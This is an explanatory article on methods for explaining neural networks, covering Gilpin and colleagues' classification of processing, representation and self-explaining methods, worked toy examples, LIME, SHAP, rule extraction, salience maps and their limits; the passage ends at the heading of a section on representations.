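# Explanation methods for neural networks, classified by what they explain: processing, representations, or self-explaining architectures

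## The three kinds of explanation and the questions they answer

An explanation method for a neural network is a way to give people an understandable account of how the network works. A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, into outputs, such as the name of the object in it. Engineers choose the network's overall layout, but a training procedure sets the numbers inside it, so the people who build a network usually cannot say how it reaches a given answer. Researchers have devised many methods for finding out. Some explain a single answer, some describe the information inside the network, and some are built into networks designed to be readable.

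A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, as the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* explains, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

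Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and repeat every step exactly, but can still fail to understand the network because there are so many weights and steps. *Explaining Explanations*, an MIT survey by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 5×10^7 learned parameters (the weights and biases) and uses about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify one image. A person checking one operation per second would need more than three hundred years for a single image, and would only confirm that the network gives the output it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the full record of a network's computation the "straightforward explanation". It exists for every network, but they think it is rarely a good explanation because it is neither concise nor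 illuminating.

Any explanation a person can use leaves out nearly all of the network's computation. What it should keep depends on what the person wants to know, and Gilpin's group sorted the methods on that basis.

### The 2018 classification

A processing explanation answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" Gilpin and colleagues compare it to explaining a program's execution trace, the log of the steps the program took in one run. The basic problem is to reduce a computation that can involve 10^10 operations to something small. Some methods build a simpler model that imitates the network, and others highlight the small part of the input or computation that mattered most.

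A representation explanation answers the question "What information does the network contain?" It is comparable to describing a program's data structures, the tables and records that hold the data it works on. The task seems more tractable than the size of the network suggests, because ResNet's billions of operations are organized into only about 100 layers, each of which computes between 64 and 2048 channels of information per pixel. These layers are bottlenecks, and researchers can study the information that passes through a whole layer, a single unit, or a weighted combination of units.

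The remaining class consists of networks whose designers built or trained them to make their own operation easier to understand. Gilpin and colleagues mostly call them "explanation-producing systems", but "self-explaining architectures" is plainer. The program analogy doesn't cover them, and the nearest equivalent would be a program written to keep a readable log. Unlike the other classes, this one is defined by how the network was made, and what the network makes easier to understand may be its processing, its representations or something else.

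The survey lists these methods under each heading. Each column is a separate list, so entries in the same row have no special connection.

| Processing | Representation | Explanation-producing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy models | What a whole layer does | Networks with attention |
| Salience maps | What a single neuron does | Disentangled representations |
| Decision trees | What a vector (a combination of neurons) does | Scripted conversations |
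| Automatic extraction of rules | | Human evaluation |

A proxy model is a simpler model, such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests), fitted to imitate the network's outputs. Rule extraction produces if-then rules for the same purpose. A salience map scores each part of the input by how much it mattered. In the right-hand column, attention is a mechanism inside some networks that weights the information passing from one part to another, and a disentangled representation is one in which each dimension tracks a single independent property of the data, such as an object's size. "Human evaluation" is a way of testing explanations, so it is out of place in a list of methods. Gilpin (2020) left it out of lecture slides also titled *Explaining Explanations*.

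The representation column is the shortest, which Gilpin and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of evaluating such work. They say that asking users what they think of it is often inappropriate, and that it is hard to set up experiments that add or remove a representation and measure the effect on performance.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

Two very small networks illustrate how the questions differ. Each has two sensor inputs, x1 and x2, that read 0 (off) or 1 (on), and one hidden layer of two units.

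- Network A outputs ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).
- Network B outputs ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

With two sensors there are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour of both networks fits in a table.

| x1 | x2 | A: ReLU(x1 + x2) | A: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | A's output | B: ReLU(x1) | B: ReLU(x2 − x1) | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
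| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks output 1 when at least one sensor is on and 0 otherwise, but they compute this differently. Network A adds up the sensors and then subtracts 1 if both are on. In Network B, one unit copies the first sensor, and the other adds 1 only when the second sensor is on by itself.

Take the bottom row and ask why the output is 1. In A the answer is that one unit reached 2 and the other subtracted 1. In B it is that the first sensor supplied the 1 and the remaining unit stayed at zero. Now ask what information the hidden layers hold. A's hidden layer records how many sensors are on, but it has the same values, 1 and 0, whichever sensor is on alone, so nobody could recover from it which one that was. B's hidden layer separates those two cases. It has the same values, however, for "only the first sensor" and "both sensors",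 so the count is lost. A method that looks only at inputs and outputs could discover none of this, at least while the inputs stay at 0 or 1. (Set both sensors to one half and the outputs part company: A gives 1 and B gives 0.5.)

The same thing happens in more realistic networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to catch duplicates. Sun and Toneva wrote each procedure into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The researchers then scored pairs of networks from 0 to 1, with a high score meaning that the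 pair's internal representations could not be used to distinguish their procedures. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so networks that behaved almost identically had clearly different internals.

These cases are all built by hand, and training seldom produces networks that are so easy to read. *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the example of a network with two hidden units for the rule "if x then y, else z". In the handwritten version, the hidden units are ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(−x + z), and the purpose of each is easy to see. Training on the same task produced a network that was right to within 1%, but one of its hidden units was ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84). Another training run can give quite different weights. According to the textbook, even a network this small is hard to explain, and weights as tidy as the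 handwritten ones do not arise in practice.

### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the explanation. It depends as much on the person as on the explanation, which must be simple enough to follow and use words that mean something to its user. Completeness is how accurately the explanation describes the network's operation. An explanation is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the network's behaviour in more situations.

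Network A shows the tradeoff between how easy an explanation is to understand and how much it predicts. "It outputs 1 if either sensor is on" is very easy to understand and predicts all four outputs, but it doesn't predict what happens when a sensor is stuck at one half or a hidden unit is damaged. "It counts the sensors that are on and subtracts one if both are" is a little harder to understand but predicts more, for instance that A would output 2 with both sensors on if the second hidden unit were disabled. The formula covers every case and is still readable for A, but for ResNet it is the three-hundred-year list. According to the survey, the most accurate explanations of large networks are hard for people to interpret, and the easiest ones often have little predictive power.

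The survey argues against simply choosing the level of detail that people like best, citing Herman (2017), *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People tend to understand a model better and trust it more when it matches their expectations. Past a certain point, researchers who score explanations by asking people are therefore rewarding agreement with the user's mistaken picture of the model. Herman expects the effect to compound, because methods that score well get published and copied by later researchers.

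This is why Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, rather than at a single point. A method should be able to give a fuller explanation, even if it is harder to understand, to anyone who asks for one. Herman describes how this could work for decision trees. One first fits the most accurate tree available, perhaps forty levels deep, and then cuts it to ten levels for a human reader. Because both trees exist, anyone can measure how much accuracy the cut lost. Gilpin and colleagues also call it fundamentally unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust when users cannot understand its limitations, and worse to tune the description to hide the system's undesirable features.

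The proposal is easiest to carry out for proxy models, because their size and their agreement with the network can both be measured. It is much less clear what the curve would be for a salience map or a one-sentence explanation in English.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Later writers mostly use another pair of terms for the same worry. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sentences that sound like human reasons, but they may have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a program's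 prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

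Faithfulness also differs from completeness, although papers often treat them as the same. The statement "A's second hidden unit is above zero only when both sensors are on" is true of network A but predicts very little about its output, so it is faithful but far from complete. Conversely, B's formula, if offered as an explanation of A, would predict A's output correctly on all four inputs but be wrong about every step in between. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, this explanation has behavioural faithfulness because the outputs agree, but lacks explanatory faithfulness because the intermediate values do not.

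A method that gave the same step-by-step account of both A and B would be wrong about at least one of them. This conflicts with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical decisions must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without judging whether it is correct.

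A harder question is whether a network has a single true account for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. If an account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, even when researchers intervene on them, its success would be a miracle unless it were at least roughly true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) present evidence against a single account. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An exhaustive search found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR alone. For each part, there were on average about 536 ways to label its units as logic gates consistently with the activations. They also used a stricter test, in which an algorithm has to respond to interventions as the network does. They tested only two algorithms,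 and both passed, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

These networks are tiny, and the labels allowed only on-or-off values, so the numbers probably do not carry over to large models. But Méloux and colleagues report that the count rose steeply as they made the networks bigger, and fell when they trained one network on several tasks. It seems safest to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend for a different reason. They argue that an explanation is always an approximation, so someone can always find an input on which it fails, and users need to know whether it is faithful enough for their purpose.

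### What each class leaves unanswered

*Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up paper, examines how well the three classes serve people outside the field. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know which fact about them decided it and what would have to change for them to be approved, such as another $1,000 a month in income. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the police and the insurers want to know why it happened and whether anything could have prevented it. In both cases people are asking why an output occurred and how it could have been different. The paper describes what each class of explanation can and cannot tell them.

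| Class | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Why did these inputs matter most? What would change the output? |
| Representation | What information does the network contain? | Why does a representation matter for the output? How did the network learn it? |
| Explanation-producing | Given an output or decision, how can the network explain its behaviour? | What information contributed to the output? How could the network produce a different one? |

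The middle row is the most persuasive. A researcher may establish that one of A's hidden units marks the case where both sensors are on without knowing that the network uses it to subtract. The top row looks too strict, because the 2018 survey's own example of a salience map comes from covering parts of an image and observing how the output changes, which at least partly answers what would change it. Gilpin and colleagues say that networks that produce their own explanations come close to answering why an output occurred, but they question whether those explanations are faithful to the model's internal decisions.

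The table shows the purpose of the classification, even if a reader disputes some of its cells. Gilpin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that two methods which claim to address the same overall problem may "be answering very different questions". They drew up the classes so that researchers could see more precisely what each method had achieved. Suppose one researcher reports that networks A and B respond identically to their sensors, and another reports that only A registers when both sensors are on. Both are right, and neither result is evidence against the other.

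## Explaining processing with proxy models and salience maps

The methods that explain a single output fall into two families, proxy models and salience maps. Both count as explanations of processing, but several of these methods don't examine hidden units and treat the network only as a function from inputs to outputs. This limits what they can reveal about networks A and B, which differ mainly in their internals.

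### LIME

The best-known proxy method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME is model-agnostic because it needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. It is local because the proxy has to imitate the model only near one input, such as a single photograph. A linear formula may fit well enough there, even though the network's whole behaviour may be far too complicated for one.

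Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf". LIME explains the label as follows.

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. A list of ones and zeros records which patches are present. (For text, the list records which words are present.)
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
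4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the lists of ones and zeros, using only a few patches.

The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

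Here f(z) is the network's output for an altered copy z, z′ is that copy's list of ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the proxy's prediction. The nearness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the proxy at K patches or words by making Ω(g) infinite above that number. Finding the best K patches exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then refits the weights by least squares.

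Ribeiro's group first tested LIME on classifiers whose important words they already knew. They trained these classifiers to label product reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. These were simple models, however, and the group acknowledges that LIME can fail. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro" because of a tint that covers the whole image, no selection of patches can explain the label. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear proxy. Users can measure how far the proxy's outputs differ from the model's on the altered copies.

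### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues then deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

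The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the other two misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

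| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that a proxy can expose a shortcut that people would otherwise only suspect, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and the planted flaw was easy to see in patches.

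A larger test in the same paper used an unplanted flaw. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing many such words produced a second classifier that did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on religious web pages collected separately (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. They were somewhat less good at this with a cruder explanation method, but still did well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing influential words at all.

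### How SHAP changes the weighting

LIME's nearness weights are a reasonable but unproven choice. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived a replacement from a list of requirements. Their method, SHAP, also gives every feature a score. The scores must add up to the model's output for the input being explained, and a missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley values, which come from the branch of game theory about dividing a group's earnings among its members, meet all three requirements. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

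Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression yields exactly these values if a sample with k of the M features present has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. Nearness to the original no longer decides the weight. With ten features, a sample that keeps only one of them counts as much as a sample that keeps nine, and each counts seventy times as much as a sample that keeps five. When all features are present, or none, the weight is infinite, which forces the proxy to match the model exactly at those two points.

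The proof assumes a disputable definition of a "missing" feature. SHAP defines the model's output with some features missing as its average output given the remaining ones. That average is hard to compute, so programs usually fill in the missing features as if all features were independent. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose approximations assume independent features and a linear model. With medical records, assuming independence can mean running the model on impossible patients, such as a pregnant man.

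### Rules and trees extracted from a network

A decision tree or a set of if-then rules can express a condition such as "if income is low and debt is high", which a list of weights cannot. Researchers extract such rules from networks in two main ways. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its outputs. Decompositional methods also use the activations of the hidden layers.

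*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016), one of the decompositional methods in the 2018 survey, extends an older algorithm from one hidden layer to any number. It works backwards from the output. It first runs the training examples through the network and fits a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer's activations. Each branch point in that tree is a condition such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". For each condition, DeepRED fits another tree that uses the previous layer's activations to predict whether the condition holds, and it repeats this until it reaches the inputs. It then substitutes the rules from these trees into one another, layer by layer, until only conditions on the inputs remain.

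One can do this by hand for the two small networks. In A, the output can be predicted from whether the first hidden unit is above 0.5, which happens if x1 is on, or if x1 is off and x2 is on. In B, the first tree uses both hidden units, but after substitution the final rules are the same as A's. The intermediate rules differ, so DeepRED detects a difference that LIME cannot. But A's intermediate rules omit the unit that subtracts 1, because the other unit is enough to predict whether the output is 1. A tree fitted to activations records what predicts the output, so it may omit parts of the network's computation.

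These rules are short because the networks are tiny. Zilke and colleagues also built a network with eight on-off inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. Flipping any one input always changes the answer, so no rule can leave an input out. A correct rule set needs 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in all. DeepRED found a set of that size from 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and these rules agreed with the network on the other 106. A tree fitted to the same examples without the hidden layers did no better than chance. Using the hidden layers clearly helped, but few people would call the resulting rules readable. Comparisons between inputs are also hard to express, because each test in these trees compares one input with a fixed number. A rule like "x1 is greater than x2" becomes a long series of such tests.

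Substitution adds to the growth. If a rule has three conditions and each can come about in five ways, it becomes 125 rules, and the multiplication repeats at every layer. Zilke's group limited each run to 10,000 megabytes of memory and 24 hours, and about 46% of the runs hit one of the limits, mostly memory. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which avoids the multiplication by replacing all of a rule's conditions at once. The paper compared ECLAIRE with an updated DeepRED on a network that had learned the XOR of two of its ten inputs. DeepRED produced 9,150 rules on average, though the number varied enormously between runs, and agreed with the network on 88% of test cases. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules and agreed on 91%.

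Even so, ECLAIRE did poorly on a network trained to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. The network had only two hidden layers and was 95% accurate, but ECLAIRE's rules agreed with it only 56% of the time. A variant that also used the raw inputs reached 65% agreement with more than 1,800 rules. Progress has been gradual. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), a system based on logic programming, still builds on C5.0, a successor to the tree-fitting algorithm in DeepRED.

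### Three ways to compute a salience map

The most direct way is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of an image at a time with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. They wanted to know whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. The score of a region is

F(x) − F(x with the region covered),

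where F is the network's output for the class in question. A large drop means that the network's answer depended on that region. The method needs one run of the network for each position of the square, and the scores can depend on the square's size and colour.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient instead. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one image x₀ a linear formula approximates it:

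F(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, with w = ∂F/∂x at x₀.

The salience of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w, or the largest of the three values if the image is in colour. One backward pass through the network gives the entire map. Simonyan's group used their maps to draw boxes around objects and entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in images. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, not on marked positions. The pixels it was sensitive to evidently tended to lie on the object. However, locating objects does not test whether a map is faithful to the network, because the network may really be using the background.

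Gradients have a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it plainly produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

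IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to the output difference, F(x) − F(x′). In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network relies heavily on that pixel.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by stating axioms that an attribution method should satisfy, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP. They took this approach because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution from a misbehaving network or from the effects of unnatural test images. Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later proofs derive it from other axioms,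 but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs make integrated gradients a natural choice within its family but do not show that everyone should use a method from that family.

### One input, several answers

Networks A and B both output 1 at the input (1,1), where both sensors are on. This input is a good test case because either sensor alone would have been enough to produce that output.

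Fitting a linear proxy to all four inputs, weighted equally, gives 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. It predicts 0.25 with both sensors off, 0.75 with one on and 1.25 with both on, so each prediction is off by 0.25 but on the correct side of 0.5. The fit uses only outputs, so it is the same for A and B. Without (0,0), the three remaining outputs are all 1, so the best proxy is the constant 1, and both sensors have weight 0.

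LIME falls between these extremes. Suppose it samples all four combinations equally often and measures squared distance by the number of sensors switched off. If the original has weight 1 and copies with one sensor off have weight a, each sensor's weight in the proxy is a/(1 + a). That is 0.33 for a = 0.5 and 0.09 for a = 0.1. Narrowing the neighbourhood lowers a, which can change the explanation from "both sensors matter" to "neither matters much" even though the network stays the same. SHAP doesn't allow this choice. Its infinite weights force the proxy to equal 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), so each sensor gets 0.5.

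Integrated gradients raises both of A's sensors together from 0 to 1. The output rises until both sensors reach 0.5, then stays at 1. Each sensor's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each sensor gets a score of 0.5. A's plain gradient is zero because the output is flat at the end of the path.

| Calculation at (1,1) | A: x1, x2 | B: x1, x2 | Question the numbers answer |
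|---|---|---|---|
| Linear proxy, four inputs weighted equally | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | How much higher is the output, on average, when this sensor is on? |
| Linear proxy without (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | How much higher is it, given that at least one sensor is on? |
| SHAP, with "missing" taken as "off" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | How much does this sensor add when they come on one at a time, averaged over both orders? |
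| Occlusion of one sensor | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Would the output change if this sensor alone were off? |
| Gradient | 0, 0 | undefined | Would a tiny change in this sensor change the output? |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 0.5, 0.5 | undefined | How much of the rise from 0 to 1 is due to this sensor if both rise together? |

The undefined entries arise because B contains ReLU(x2 − x1), which has no single slope at its corner, where the two sensors are equal. The whole path from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along that corner. Software usually treats the slope there as zero, and would then report 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. A baseline of (0, 0.01) instead assigns all the attribution to the second sensor, and (0.01, 0) assigns it all to the first. Real networks have far more units, so the corner of one ReLU rarely matters this much, but the example shows how strongly an attribution can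 depend on the baseline.

All the defined numbers in the table are correct, but none of them describes how A or B computes its output. For some methods this is deliberate. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions, even if their internal computations differ. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) always gives the same output as A, but at (1,1) its hidden units are both 0, while A's are 2 and 1. Integrated gradients would give both networks the same scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP also satisfies the axiom, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through the network layer by layer, do not.

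Two training runs can produce networks with different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan's group consider it a defect if a method explains these networks differently, and their axiom of implementation invariance rules this out. The axiom is reasonable if the question is which inputs the output depends on, but a method that satisfies it cannot help someone who wants to know what steps the network took.

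### Unnatural inputs

Most of these methods run the network on unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with grey holes. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output may drop on such an image only because the network was not trained on anything like it. They were criticizing other methods, but the problem also affects their own to some extent, since it runs the network on a series of dimmed copies of a photograph, starting from a black image.

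Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest owner could exploit the problem. They built classifiers that used a protected attribute, such as race, to decide on records that looked real, and a harmless attribute on records that looked like the artificial ones LIME and SHAP generate. A separate detector, trained to tell the two kinds of record apart, chose which attribute to use. Because the explanations rested largely on artificial records, they could point to the harmless attribute while race decided the outcomes for real people. One of the test cases used data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

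The attack requires a model owner who wants to deceive, so it is little evidence against explanations of honestly built models. More realistic samples would also be harder for the detector to distinguish from real inputs. An auditor who holds real records can check whether the proxy agrees with the classifier on them, and under this attack it often would not. But both remedies require knowing what real inputs look like, whereas part of LIME's appeal was that anyone with access to the model's outputs could use it.

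### Disagreement and the impossibility theorems

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They add that some methods are insensitive to the network's parameters, and that others react to input changes that make no difference to the network.

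Some disagreement between methods is harmless. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one all the way along the path. The Shapley method gives each number half because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". As with the zeros and halves for network A, the two methods measure different things, and users who know which one they want to measure can choose between them. It is more worrying when one method gives different results for the same measurement because of a setting that few users think about, such as LIME's neighbourhood width.

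*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some attribution scores can be no better than random guessing for certain questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether the output would change if one feature changed a little. This holds even when everyone computes the scores in the same way. The theorems apply to any reasonably rich class of models, including neural networks, and to methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, which have two properties. Their scores sum to the output difference, and if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

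At (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients give each sensor a score of 0.5 in both network A and the plain average (x1 + x2)/2. If the first sensor drops to 0.9, the average drops by 0.05 but A's output stays at 1, a difference no one could have predicted from the scores.

Attribution can still be useful despite these theorems, which concern what the scores imply when almost nothing is assumed about the model. Someone who knows that a model is close to linear can infer much more. The theorems also do not apply to the plain gradient, because its scores need not sum to the output difference. The gradient measures the effect of small changes, so it distinguishes the two models, giving 0 for A and 0.5 for the average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first and then testing it by running the model on suitable inputs, which can work better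 than more elaborate attribution methods. For A, that would mean trying 0.9 and looking at the output.

### Proxies as scientific models

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) questions whether a proxy is an explanation in the ordinary sense. It compares proxies to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know where it fails, but someone who receives a linear proxy for one decision usually doesn't know which other cases it holds for, and may take it for a description of the whole system. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect most such methods to be, at best, reliable locally and misleading globally.

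They also doubt that one weight per feature can describe how a decision depends on several features together. In their example, taken from the computer scientist Tim Miller, someone believes that an insect with six legs and four wings is a bee. If told that it has three wings, the person still thinks it is a bee, which has presumably lost one. If told that it has two, the person might think it is a fly. The person would accept that it is a spider only if told both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. A single weight therefore cannot express the importance of the wings, which depends on the legs and on how much the number of wings changes.

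People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. According to research in philosophy and the social sciences that Mittelstadt and colleagues review, they expect a short selection of causes and a chance to ask further questions. A table of weights offers little of this, but an expert can use it as what the paper calls a "do it yourself kit". Within the range where the proxy is accurate, the expert can work out what would happen if the data were different, or what would have to change to get another result. This provides more than an explanation of one decision would. LIME measures how badly its proxy fits, which is a first step towards stating that range, but only for the artificial samples it has drawn. Mittelstadt and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers in the field generally avoided testing where their approximations hold.

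### Use on language models

All of these methods predate today's language models and are harder to apply to them than to classifiers. A classifier produces one set of scores for each input, whereas a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attribution therefore usually explains the choice of a single token, and a long answer would require hundreds of attributions. Estimating Shapley values also requires adding the input's features one by one and running the model each time, so even a single ordering of a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1,000 runs. Integrated gradients needs less computation but requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service generally do not give.

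Few studies have directly compared these methods on language models. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) tested three of them on DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" and gave similar results when repeated. SHAP's scores varied noticeably between runs and changed with small differences in input formatting or the choice of background data. Attention rollout, which combines the model's attention weights across its layers, was the fastest but often highlighted punctuation and a special marker at the start of the text.

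SHAP's instability is a useful finding because it concerns one method on one model, but the ranking of the methods deserves less weight. Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A method that highlighted "wonderful" in every positive review would do well by that standard even if the model relied on something else. The paper also reports no numerical scores, and its results may not carry over to the models people now use, which are much larger than DistilBERT.

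Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, still recommend SHAP, LIME and salience maps for debugging, initial audits and deciding which cases need a closer look, because the methods are fast and work at the level of individual tokens. They consider the methods insufficient for explaining a model's internal computation. Researchers have begun to apply attribution to internal activations as well as inputs, to trace how information develops from layer to layer. This goes beyond the input-output function, but the scores are informative only if someone has first established what the activations represent.

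## Explaining representations by layer, neuron and direction

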